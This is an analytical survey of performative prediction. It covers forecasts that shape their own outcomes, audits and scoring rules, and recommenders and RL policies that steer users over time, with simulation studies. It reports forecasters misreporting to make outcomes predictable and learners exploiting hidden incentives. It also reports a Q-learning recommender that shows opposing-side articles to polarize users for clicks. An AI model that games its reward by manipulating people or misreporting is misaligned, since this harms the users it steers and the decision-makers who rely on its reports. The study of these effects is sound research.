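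When Oesterheld and colleagues simulated straight-line response functions with two outcomes, some cases reached these limits exactly for every slope up to 0.5. For these functions, solving the balance equation shows that the optimal forecast is (1 − L)/(1 − 2L) times as far from 50% as the fixed point is, where L is the slope, capped at 0% or 100%. With a fixed point of 60% and a slope of 0.25, the best forecast is 65%. With a slope of 0.4, it is 80%, although the event then happens only 68% of the time. At slopes of 0.5 or more, the best forecast is always 0% or 100%, except when the fixed point is exactly 50%.

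The incentive to make such an error can be small. In the case with a slope of 0.4, overstating the chance by 12 points lowers the expected loss only from 0.24 to 0.232. A forecaster who calculates the optimum exactly would still make the error, but a learning algorithm working from noisy outcomes might need thousands of forecasts to detect the gain. A large error at the optimum is therefore weak evidence that training would produce it.

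Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes. They generated 1,000 response functions at random and dropped 52 for which the calculation didn't finish within two minutes. Across the remaining 948, the distance between the optimal forecast and the resulting probabilities had a mean of 0.10 and a median of 0.076. A distance of 0.10 is about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. They conclude that errors above 5–10% are common in their toy setting. The size of the error correlated more strongly with the location of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength of the reaction (0.31).

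However, the random functions gave the forecaster a great deal of influence. Based on the reported averages, outcomes moved about 0.56 times as far as the forecast in the direction where the reaction was strongest. A newspaper's forecast of a bank run might have that much influence, but a single forecaster's view of next year's inflation probably doesn't. With less influence, the errors would be smaller.

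### A repair for two outcomes

For an event that either happens or doesn't, the operator can make the error as small as desired. The balance equation holds for any smooth proper score in the form

p − R(p) = R′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p),

where G′ is the slope of the honest score and G″ its curvature. The slope measures how much the forecaster gains from a change in the true probability, and the curvature measures how much a misreport costs. An operator who wants accuracy needs a score that curves sharply in relation to its slope. An exponential function does this everywhere. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K, and the error can't exceed L/K.

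This guarantee makes the stakes vary enormously with the true probability. Suppose L is 0.5 and the operator wants an error of at most one percentage point, so K has to be 50. A small misreport then loses the forecaster e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as much reward when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%. No employer could pay people on such a scale, and Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an AI model trained this way might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. They also prove that the stakes vary exponentially under every proper rule with the same guarantee.

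Even this rule doesn't make the forecaster neutral. Since the exponential score rises with p, a forecaster facing several fixed points would score best near the highest one, which in the bank example is a 90% chance of a run. The operator could reverse this by scoring the chance that the bank survives, but only if someone already knows which outcome is desirable.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given strength. The possible forecasts over three outcomes form a triangle, which contains curves along which every honest forecast would earn the same score. A small misreport along one of these curves lowers the score very little. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function under which such a misreport moves the true probabilities towards values that score better, and this raises the score by more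 than the misreport lowers it. The error they can guarantee is small, at least about 0.013L by their measure of distance when L is small. Their theorem rules out a perfect fix, but not rules that would be accurate enough for most purposes. The section on remedies covers later work that changes what the operator scores or how many forecasters compete.

### Forecasts that determine what gets tested

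Often a forecast affects the world only because someone uses it to make a decision. The forecaster then says how likely success is under each option, and the decision-maker picks the option with the best chance. An advantage of these conditional forecasts is that a correct one always exists if the forecast has no influence except through the choice of option. The chance of success under each option is then the same whatever the forecaster says.

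Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) to show that the forecaster still has an incentive to steer decisions. One option succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the decision-maker takes the better option and the forecaster's expected squared loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the better option succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker takes the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19.

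Nobody can catch this lie from the results, because nobody tries the option that the forecaster lied about, and every forecast that can be checked is perfectly accurate. Boeken and colleagues give a traffic version, in which a forecaster falsely announces a terrible jam on an unpredictable road so that all the drivers take a predictable one. They prove that, unless an ordinary scoring rule is close to constant, there are situations of this type in which correct forecasts don't earn the highest expected score, even for the options that people go on to choose.

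Here the decision-maker loses directly, since the chance of success drops from 50% to 25% so that the forecaster can have an easier task.

### Would audits keep a forecaster honest?

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models a client who suspects manipulation and might inspect the forecaster's working papers and impose a fine for misreporting. An event has probability p before anyone forecasts it, and an honest forecaster announces p. In the "drift" version, the true probability then moves a fraction α of the way towards the forecast. In the "reversion" version, confident forecasts push it towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters hear that victory is certain and stay at home.

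The expected fine is k/2 times the square of the misreport, where k combines the size of the penalty with the chance of detection. Under drift and the quadratic score, with k above 4α − 2, the forecaster's best announcement is

p + α(2p − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

or 0% or 100% if the formula goes beyond those limits. Take an event with a 70% chance and a drift of one half. With no audits, the best announcement is 100%. With k = 2 it is 80%, and with k = 8 it is 72.5%. Audits reduce the exaggeration, but no finite fine removes it. The fine grows with the square of the misreport, so the first small step away from the truth costs almost nothing, while the benefit of that step is proportional to its size. Chan proves this for both versions of the model and every strictly proper rule, except when p is 0%, 50% or 100%.

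Removing the reward for accuracy does work in the model. If the forecaster is paid a flat fee and fined when an audit finds a misreport, they can do better only by reducing the expected fine, and announcing p reduces it to zero. But an auditor has to know something about p to detect a misreport, and a client with that knowledge has less need for a forecaster. Chan acknowledges this and adds that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

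In the reversion version, it is also unclear what counts as an honest forecast. Suppose the event has a 90% chance before any forecast is announced. By Chan's formula, announcing 90% lowers the chance to about 64%, so a forecaster on a flat fee would honestly publish a figure that is 26 points too high. An accurate forecast would be about 78%, because announcing that figure makes it the actual chance. A forecaster paid by the quadratic score and never audited would announce about 70%, and the event would then happen 83% of the time. This forecaster understates the chance because a more confident forecast would make the event less predictable. The misreport is in the opposite direction from the one in the bank example, but it also brings the outcome closer to certainty than an accurate forecast would.

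### The Predict-O-Matic

In these models, the forecaster knows how people will react and looks for the forecast with the best score. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company builds a machine of this kind for everyone to use. An intern points out that the machine's forecasts will affect what happens. If it forecasts that shares will rise, people will buy them and they will rise, and the same goes for a fall. Several different forecasts would each come true if the machine gave them. If the choice among them depends on accuracy, the machine has a reason to give the one that makes the world easiest to predict.

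The story is a thought experiment, not evidence about any real system. It is useful because it isolates the premise that the machine compares possible prophecies by the score each would earn. John_Maxwell (2019) questioned that premise two days after the story appeared, in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*. He suggested that the machine's model of the world might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic, known for making accurate predictions, without the machine identifying that object as itself. Such a machine wouldn't treat its forecast as a choice with consequences.

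It could still produce self-fulfilling forecasts. If the gloomy forecasts about banks in its records have usually come true, it may make another, and depositors will fulfil it by withdrawing their money. But this machine would be extrapolating from experience and would have no tendency to seek out the most predictable future.

The bank example lets us check how much the premise matters. Suppose the newspaper simply retrains its system, replacing each forecast with the frequency of runs that followed it at similar banks. If the forecast starts at 50%, runs follow 47.6% of the time, so the system lowers its forecast and continues down to 10%. If it starts at 70%, runs follow 71.8% of the time, and the forecast climbs to 90%. Forecasts that start below 60% move to the safer fixed point, and those that start above 60% move to the more dangerous one. As in the parable, the system ends at a prophecy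 that comes true, but the procedure never compares the score at 10% with the score at 90%.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that this holds for a wide class of procedures. Under a strictly proper score, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. Under technical conditions, they also prove that a learner has no regret in the long run, in the previous section's sense, if and only if its average forecasting error goes to zero. Such a learner may switch between fixed points forever. This kind of regret ignores how people would have reacted to a different forecast. If regret includes that reaction, only learners that approach the optimum have none.

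Prediction markets are similar if no trader holds too much of the capital. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, the public forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital, and each trader's incentive to misreport is proportional to that weight. Under squared error, a trader with 1% of the capital in a market where L is 0.5 would misstate the probability by at most a quarter of a percentage point. A large trader has the same incentive to exaggerate as a lone forecaster, in proportion to its share of the capital.

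Other procedures do take the forecast's effect into account. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the algorithm tries varied outputs and makes those that earned more reward more likely. The reward for each forecast therefore reflects its effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this kind of training pushes a system towards the optimal forecast rather than a fixed point. They say the same of training a system to estimate the score of each possible forecast and then choosing the forecast with the highest estimate.

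Even an algorithm that counts the effect of its forecast will compare distant prophecies only if it searches widely enough. In the bank example, an algorithm of this kind that makes only small adjustments would move to about 3% from any starting point below roughly 52%, and to 100% from any starting point above that. Only a search across the whole range would find that announcing that a run is certain scores better than announcing that the bank is almost certainly safe. A system that starts at 55% would move to 10% under retraining but to 100% under the small-step search.

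The intern's conclusion therefore requires a forecaster that includes its own influence in the score and searches broadly enough to compare one future with another. But a developer can also make that comparison from outside the learner. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a developer who tries many learning algorithms and keeps the one with the highest total score over a long run. Like the A/B test of the electricity forecasts, this choice would favour any algorithm that happened to make its own task easier.

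## Reward over many rounds: when changing the population pays

In the models so far, people react only to the latest prediction. But a viewer who has spent a month watching two channels still has that habit at the next visit. When earlier predictions have lasting effects like this, a predictor that gives up accuracy now can make up for it in later rounds.

The standard model for such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule that gives the next state, or its probabilities, from the current state and action. Here the state is the population, the action is the set of predictions, and the reward is accuracy. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t rounds away is multiplied by gᵗ, where g is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so at g = 0.9 a reward ten rounds away counts for 35% of its value. A myopic predictor,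 which is rewarded only for the present prediction, has g = 0.

### Steering as an investment

In an invented example, a recommender has two kinds of user. It mispredicts unsettled users, who choose a bit of everything, 30% of the time, and habitual users 5% of the time. Everyone starts out unsettled. The operator can either predict each user's choices as accurately as possible or push a narrow range of items. Each round of pushing lowers accuracy by two percentage points but turns 10% of the remaining unsettled users into habitual ones.

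Without pushing, the error rate stays at 30%. With pushing, it is 32% in the first round. In the second round, 90% of users are still unsettled, so the error rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% + 2%, or 29.5%. In the third, it is 27.25%. Pushing therefore produces more total errors over two rounds but fewer over three, so an operator who compared the totals after two rounds would conclude that pushing had failed.

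After t rounds of pushing, the error rate is 0.07 + 0.25 × 0.9ᵗ. The discounted loss over all rounds is therefore

0.07/(1 − g) + 0.25/(1 − 0.9g),

compared with 0.30/(1 − g) without pushing. At g = 0.9 these come to about 2.02 and 3.0. Permanent pushing pays only if g exceeds about 0.47, which is a low bar. At that value, more than half of the total weight still falls on the present round.

The general condition shows what the answer depends on. Let Δ be the difference in error between the two kinds of user, h the share of unsettled users that each round of steering converts, and c its cost in accuracy per round. Permanent steering pays if

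c < Δ · hg/(1 − g + hg).

The fraction is the discounted share of all rounds that users spend in the habitual state. In the example, at g = 0.9, steering would gain up to 11.8 points of accuracy a round, nearly six times what the operator gives up by steering. But if steering converted 1% of unsettled users a round instead of 10%, it would gain only 2.06 points, roughly what the operator gives up.

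An operator can also stop. Let C(u) be the lowest discounted loss attainable when a share u of users is unsettled. It is the smaller of two amounts:

- without pushing, 0.05 + 0.25u + g · C(u);
- with pushing, 0.07 + 0.25u + g · C(0.9u).

Each adds the loss in the present round to the discounted loss from the population that the action leaves behind. At g = 0.9, the best plan is to push for 23 rounds, until fewer than 9% of users are unsettled, and then to stop. This lowers the total only slightly, from 2.02 to 2.01, but it would matter a great deal to an auditor. Anyone who examined the service after the 23rd round would find honest, accurate predictions and a population that happened to be easy to predict. (If stopping is allowed, a single round of pushing pays once g exceeds 0.44.)

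### Average error, total error and users who leave

The example held the number of users fixed. Suppose instead that a service makes one prediction per user, and has 80 users whom it predicts correctly 95% of the time and 20 whom it predicts correctly 60% of the time. On average, it makes 88 correct predictions. If the 20 leave, its accuracy rises from 88% to 95%, but its correct predictions fall from 88 to 76. Their departure therefore increases a reward for average accuracy, as in the first section's example, but reduces a reward for the number of correct predictions.

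Scoring the total number of errors instead of the average still rewards the change in population, because the total also falls, from 12 to 4. Rewarding correct predictions is equivalent to penalizing errors only when the population is fixed. If people can leave, a penalty for errors is lowest when there are no users, because each user can only add to it.

A predictor's accuracy can affect which users stay. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a service whose users are more likely to leave when their loss is higher. In each round, a group consists of the members who stayed plus some newcomers, and the operator retrains on everyone present. In one example, half of the users have the value −1 and half have +1, and the service publishes a single estimate for everyone. An estimate of 0 gives each user a squared loss of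 1. The probability that a user stays is e raised to minus the loss, which is about 37% here.

This balance is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, retraining moves the estimate towards it, so more of its members stay and more of the other group leave. Suppose each group gains 100 newcomers a round. By the model's equations, each group starts with about 158 members, and a small imbalance grows by about 10% a round. The estimate eventually approaches the larger group's value, and that group's members then hardly leave. The average loss falls towards zero, but the total loss rises from 316 a round to about 407, because about 102 members of the smaller group, nearly all newcomers, still use the service each round, each with a loss close to 4.

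As with the retrained coin, the population has become much more predictable, although the operator never rewarded this. Retraining only fitted the predictor to the users who were present.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested whether accuracy affects people's willingness to stay. They asked 1,000 online workers to copy tweets using autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of African-American English and standard American English. The workers then reported how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers used these answers in their model to simulate later rounds. Retention among users of the minority dialect was 0.70 with ordinary training and 0.85 with a method that gives extra weight to the examples with the highest loss. The experiment supports the link between accuracy and retention, but workers who said they would quit might not have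 done so, and the group shrank only in the simulation.

People may also leave for reasons unrelated to error. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), retention can depend on the share of applicants a lender rejects. An applicant the lender approves by mistake adds to the model's error but has good reason to stay, so this kind of attrition doesn't necessarily remove the people who are hardest to predict.

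### When the population responds slowly

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the distribution map to populations with memory, where the next population depends on the present one as well as on the deployed model. For example, a fixed share of people might adjust to the new model each round while the rest stay as they were. News of the model might also reach some groups later than others, so that one group reacts to the current model while another reacts to the model from two rounds ago.

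The sensitivity ε limits how far the next population can move when either the model or the present population changes. If ε is below 1 and the operator keeps the same model, the population settles at a single distribution, wherever it started. Retraining converges to a stable combination of model and population if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where β and γ are the smoothness and convexity of the loss. For squared error, ε must therefore be below 1/2, whereas the limit without memory was 1. The limit is stricter because the effects of earlier models accumulate.

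One of their examples goes beyond the limit. Suppose each outcome equals 1 + 0.6 times the previous outcome + 0.6 times the forecast, and the forecast has to be at least 1. Retraining sets each forecast equal to the last outcome. If the outcome starts at 1, it goes to 2.2, then 3.64, and grows forever, as does the error. If the forecaster always announced 1 instead, the outcome would settle at 4 and the squared error at 9. This constant forecast does worse than retraining in rounds two to five and better from the sixth round on, so it too gives up reward early to earn more later. However, the outcome has no randomness, and the forecaster gains by stopping it from growing forever, without making anyone more predictable.

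Brown and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest loss on the population it eventually produces. They prove that its distance from any stable model is at most 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)), where L again limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This is the earlier bound for populations without memory, divided by 1 − ε, so memory doubles the bound at ε = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at ε = 0.9. The theorem limits how far retraining can end up from the optimum, but it doesn't give a method for reaching it.

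Their definition also leaves out part of the investment problem, because it covers only models that stay fixed forever and doesn't count the losses along the way. In the recommender example, pushing permanently leads to an error rate of 7%, but pushing for 100 rounds and then stopping leads to 5%. The definition also has no discount factor, so it rates pushing the same for a patient operator as for a hasty one.

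Slides for a talk on the paper give an example in which steering does remove randomness. A forecast of exactly 0 makes everyone's outcome 0.1, while any other forecast leads to outcomes with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Forecasting 0 therefore has a squared loss of 0.01, and any other forecast has a loss above 1. Forecasts other than 0 are not stable under squared error, because the best forecast for a population with a mean of 0 is 0. Brown and colleagues (2021) mistakenly describe them as stable in the slides. Retraining would alternate between 0 and 0.1, because correcting the error of 0.1 after a forecast of 0 would make outcomes random again. Brown and colleagues also leave open whether an optimal model is desirable, since a retrained recommender might push people towards more extreme and less varied preferences.

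### Policies that plan ahead

Reinforcement learning trains a system on the rewards it collects over a sequence of actions. It produces a policy, which gives an action, or probabilities for several actions, in each state. If the state includes users' habits, ordinary reinforcement learning covers the invented recommender, and its best policy is to push whenever g is above 0.44. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly point out that, in theory, performative prediction with memory is closer to a Markov decision process than the basic framework is.

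Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, also let the rules of the process depend on the policy. When a platform adopts a new policy, the reward for each action and the probabilities of moving from one state to another may change. A policy is optimal if it earns at least as much under the rules it produces as any other policy would under its own. A policy is stable if, with the rules it produces held fixed, no other policy would earn more.

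Stability therefore gives less assurance here than it did for forecasts. The comparison that defines a stable forecast leaves out the forecast's effect on the population, while the one for a stable policy leaves out only the policy's effect on the rules and includes everything it does to people under them. In the recommender example, pushing converts 10% of unsettled users whichever policy the operator has adopted, so the rules are fixed and the policy that pushes is both optimal and stable. A proof that training converges to a stable policy doesn't show that the policy leaves users' habits alone, which depends on whether the designers included those habits in the state.

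Mandal and colleagues use a single-state example to show how far stable and optimal policies can differ. A policy chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a yields a reward of 1/2 − εθ, and action b yields 1/2 + εθ. Always choosing b is stable and earns 1/2 per round. Choosing a a quarter of the time earns an average of 1/2 + ε/8, the most any policy can earn. At ε = 0.2, a then yields 0.45 and b yields 0.55, for an average of 0.525. A platform might do something similar by occasionally showing a less popular item so that people don't tire of the favourite. If rewards worked as in the example, retraining would drop the less popular item, because the favourite earns more each time it is shown, and the platform would lose the gain.

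Their convergence theorem shows that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if it includes a strong enough regularizer, a penalty that discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. The penalty's strength has to exceed a threshold proportional to 1/(1 − g)⁴. With two states, g = 0.9, fixed transition probabilities and a reward sensitivity of only 0.01, that threshold is about 6,800. If the reward per round is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would far outweigh it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and retraining may well converge with a much weaker penalty. But the guarantee requires the strongest penalty at high g, where steering can increase reward the most.

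Much of the later work also aims to find a stable policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the environment's rules adjust gradually to a new policy, and combines data from several deployments to reach a stable policy faster. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies convergence to an approximately stable policy when some of the data are corrupt. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) proves convergence to a stable solution and bounds how much less reward it can earn than the optimal policy.

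Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, search directly for the optimal policy. Their method compares slightly different policies, each under the rules it produces, to estimate how reward changes with the policy, and then moves towards the better ones. They prove that it reaches an approximately optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and they describe this as the first such result.

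The proof assumes that the rules change smoothly with the policy and that every policy visits every state often enough. It also requires a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices, which must be large relative to how strongly the rules react to the policy. The policy is optimal for the reward plus this bonus, so it may not earn the most reward. If the reaction is too strong for the bonus, the guarantee weakens, and it weakens more as the reaction gets stronger. A platform with great influence over its users would therefore need a large bonus, which would pull its policy further from the one that best exploits that influence.

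Even stability is hard to reach in this setting. For forecasts, Farina and Perdomo could reach it under any reaction by mixing models at random. Mandal (September 2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves that mixing isn't enough for policies, because a different policy may lead to different states. His local test of stability weights each state by how often the deployed policies visit it, and his algorithm passes this test in the long run whatever the reaction. His global test lets the alternative policy reach different states. In one of his examples, a mixture passes the local test perfectly, but every mixture fails the global test by at least a fixed amount.

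Mandal also proves a lower limit on the global shortfall for learners that observe only the results of their own policies. This limit is proportional to the range over which policies can change the transition probabilities and to g/(1 − g), which is 9 at g = 0.9 and 99 at g = 0.99. Even the global test evaluates the alternative under the deployed policy's rules, so a learner that passed it could still earn far less than the highest long-run reward.

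### Recommendations that change tastes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe in detail how a population might change. They represent a user's tastes and each item as arrows of length 1, with a dimension for each attribute, such as a genre. The user's affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, from −1 for complete dislike to 1 for a perfect match. After each recommendation, the tastes p change to

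p + η(affinity)q,

rescaled to length 1, where q is the item and η is the size of the step. The user moves towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

If a recommender keeps showing a user an item they mildly like, they come to love it. For an item at 60° to the user's tastes, the affinity starts at 0.5. With η = 0.1, their formula gives an affinity of 0.83 after ten rounds and 0.97 after twenty. The shortfalls from a perfect score add up to only about 4.5 over all rounds, the same total as nine rounds with the affinity fixed at 0.5. The total shortfall is finite for any item the user likes at all. It is smallest for the item closest to the user's original tastes, so matching people well still helps, but less and less as the rounds go on.

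The reward here is affinity, so the model bears on Russell's claim that a system can gain reward by making users easier to satisfy, and only indirectly on predictability. If the platform has fewer items than users, users' tastes converge on the available items and vary less than before, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. The item a user has settled on is then enough to predict nearly all of that user's tastes. Even a rule that picks an agreeable item once and never changes it produces this outcome, so the recommender doesn't have to be optimized for it.

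They also consider a different reward, the similarity between a user's present and original tastes. Always showing the closest item earns little of this reward unless the item matches the user's tastes exactly, because it slowly draws those tastes away from where they started. Alternating randomly between suitable items on different sides of the user's tastes can keep those tastes nearly unchanged, provided the catalogue is varied enough and each recommendation influences the user less than the one before.

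### What works against steering

The invented recommender is a favourable case for pushing. The users converted in the first round lower the next round's error by 2.5 points, which is more than the two points lost by pushing. The example also assumes that habits last forever, that pushing never becomes less effective, that no users leave, and that the operator knows all this in advance.

Habits may wear off. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people soon tire of recommendations that are too similar, which makes the response partly self-negating. An outside shock, such as a rival service or a big news story, can also break people's routines. If a share s of habitual users becomes unsettled again each round, steering pays only if

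c < Δ · hg/(1 − g + (h + s)g).

With the original numbers, g = 0.9 and s = 0.1, steering is still worth up to 8 points of accuracy a round. But if pushing converts only 1% of unsettled users a round, it reduces the operator's total reward once s exceeds 0.4%. If pushing makes people seek more variety, h is negative, and the operator gives up reward to make the population harder to predict.

Users may also stop trusting the predictions. Palacio-Vera's forecaster needed credibility to make a public forecast come true, and a steering predictor loses credibility because it is less accurate than it could be. Suppose each round of pushing halves the share of unsettled users that the next round can convert, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. At g = 0.9, the best plan is then to push for four rounds and stop. The discounted loss is 2.70, compared with 3.0 without pushing, so falling trust removes about two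 thirds of the original gain.

Departures matter more if the operator rewards the number of correct predictions. If nobody leaves, pushing raises the discounted number of correct predictions per original user from 7.0 to 7.98. If pushing drives away an extra 1.5% of users each round, the number falls to 6.96, slightly below what the predictor would get without pushing. The average error among the remaining users is the same as it would be without the departures, so an operator who rewards average accuracy would see no reason to stop the pushing.

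Finally, the operator may not know how people respond to pushing. At a 10% conversion rate, one round of pushing lowers the error from 32% to 29.5%. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting that drop takes about 5,300 independent predictions per round. At a 1% conversion rate, the drop is smaller and detecting it takes about 540,000. A large platform could collect that many predictions in either case, but a forecaster of bank runs or elections could not. Brown and colleagues point out that repeated retraining only exploits what it has learned and never explores, so an operator who relies on it would not try pushing to learn how people respond.

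## Simulations: which learning algorithms take the opportunity

Unlike plain retraining, some training methods explore, so two algorithms with the same reward may treat the same people differently. Simulation is a good way to study this because a researcher can keep the reward and the simulated people fixed and change only the algorithm.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran experiments of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data caused by its own outputs. An incentive to cause such a shift is "present" if doing so would improve the algorithm's performance. It is "revealed" to a learner if that learner, with enough capacity and training, would come to act on it more often than chance, and "hidden" if not. It is "pursued" if the learner acts on it. For example, a recommender has an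 incentive to drive away users who are harder to predict than the rest. That incentive is hidden from an algorithm that never sees how its recommendations affect who comes back. An algorithm that does see this may still not pursue the incentive, because working out which recommendations drive people away may be too hard.

If a learner doesn't steer, the incentive may be hidden from it, or the learner may be too weak or too briefly trained to act on it. To tell these explanations apart, Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests", problems so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

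### Two unit tests

In the first test, the learner predicts two numbers in every round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, and the first always has a variance of 1. The second is also random, except that it is exactly zero whenever the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the first number in the previous round. The best honest prediction is zero for both. If the second number also has a variance of 1 when it is random, honest predictions lose 2 per round on average, while always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second loses about 1.25. The trade-off is similar to the one in the electricity example, except that the benefit arrives a round later.

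Ordinary gradient descent, which ignores the effect of predictions on later data, almost never exploited this.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the problem. At regular intervals, it scores the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to the copies' settings, such as the learning rate. In this experiment, each learner's score was its performance in the last round of the interval. Large populations trained this way often ended up predicting more than 0.5, although the loss was the same as before and each learner still used gradient descent.

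Random noise is enough to start the process. Suppose each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome. The prediction then wanders around zero and is above 0.5 in about 1.5% of rounds. A population of ten learners usually has none above 0.5, but a population of 1,000 has about 15 at any time. Those learners have a lower loss in the next round, so the outer loop is more likely to copy them. This fits Krueger and colleagues' finding that failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. Shorter intervals give gradient descent less time to correct the prediction.

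The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. It earns the following rewards:

| | Cooperated last round | Defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the total discounted reward only if the discount factor is above one half. The learner's discount factor was zero, so it should always have defected. A policy-gradient algorithm defected when used by itself, but it often cooperated when combined with population-based training and a large population. The learner was not rewarded for accurate predictions, so the test shows only that a supposedly myopic system can give up reward now to get more later.

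Cooperation emerged even when the outer loop selected after every round and so never added up rewards over time. Krueger and colleagues explain this with a population of five. If all five cooperate and one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 in that round and the outer loop copies it. But a learner that keeps defecting earns −0.5 in every later round, while the cooperators earn 0. Defecting therefore gives a learner an advantage only in the round when it switches, and defectors don't take over the population. Selection favors cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round and is being rewarded for it.

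A control experiment distinguished this mechanism from longer planning. It used a policy-gradient algorithm as the outer loop to maximize the sum of rewards over the interval, and cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one round.

The correlation can also mislead an algorithm with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually chooses the one with the higher estimate. With a discount factor of zero, these estimates are average immediate rewards. In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. When it began to defect, it earned 0.5 once and then −0.5 repeatedly, which lowered the average for defecting until the agent returned to cooperating. Both estimates stayed near −0.07.

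Krueger and colleagues produced these failures by giving the agent an artificial memory of defecting and earning −0.5, and setting the previous move to "cooperate". Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect. Even with it, only 10 of 30 runs failed, though the failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The result shows that setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it isn't evidence that Q-learning usually fails this way.

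### A news service with ten kinds of reader

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. In each round, a user arrives, and more loyal types arrive more often. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which type of article the user will choose and puts one type at the top of the page. The user's type then becomes more or less loyal depending on its interest in the top article, which represents people leaving services that don't suit them. That user type's interest in the top type of article also always grows, which represents the "illusory truth effect", the tendency to more readily believe a claim one has seen before.

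The researchers ran 20 trials with ordinary training and 20 with population-based training, using the same random seeds. In population-based training, an outer loop replaced the least accurate of 20 learners with a copy of the most accurate every ten rounds. Accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. In a typical run, the user base collapsed to a single type after a few hundred rounds.

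We can learn little about the algorithm from the collapse itself. Each visit by a satisfied type makes that type more likely to return, so under the model's rules an early lead tends to grow whichever algorithm makes the recommendations. Krueger and colleagues stress that this shift is built into the model and that their finding is the difference the outer loop makes. That difference appeared only when the starting mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

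They also compared the two methods at equal levels of accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did, and above 60% it changed them more. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. However, accuracy in this model partly results from the change in users, because a recommender with only one type of user left has much less to learn. High accuracy might therefore be an effect of that change rather than evidence that the learner was able to cause it.

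### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to remove the incentive. It rotates each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. In the first unit test, a learner that predicts more than 0.5 is still penalized for its error on the first number, but the learner that takes its place benefits from the reduction in variance. Because the outer loop compares learners with one another, steering now helps another learner and lowers the steering learner's own rank.

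Context swapping brought the results of both unit tests close to those without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented mostly cooperative behaviour in every Q-learning run.

The method failed in the news recommender. Under population-based training, it didn't noticeably change how fast or how far users shifted. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit the recommender because the copies of the user population start out the same but drift apart, so the best recommendations for one copy may become wrong for another. This is a serious limitation because real user populations also differ from one another.

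### Recommenders that maximize clicks over time

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) points out that population-based training of small networks is unlike the reinforcement learning that recent recommenders use. It defines user tampering by comparison with an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect users' preferences. A recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in that world. This is close to a test of whether training selected the system for changing users' preferences.

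Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that is rewarded for clicks. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The recommender can change users in one way, by showing them an article from the opposing side, which makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side. The researchers based this effect on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

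Q-learning found the opportunity. With left-leaning users, it showed centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. It then showed left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-leaning users, and it used the same strategy on types of user that were not in its training.

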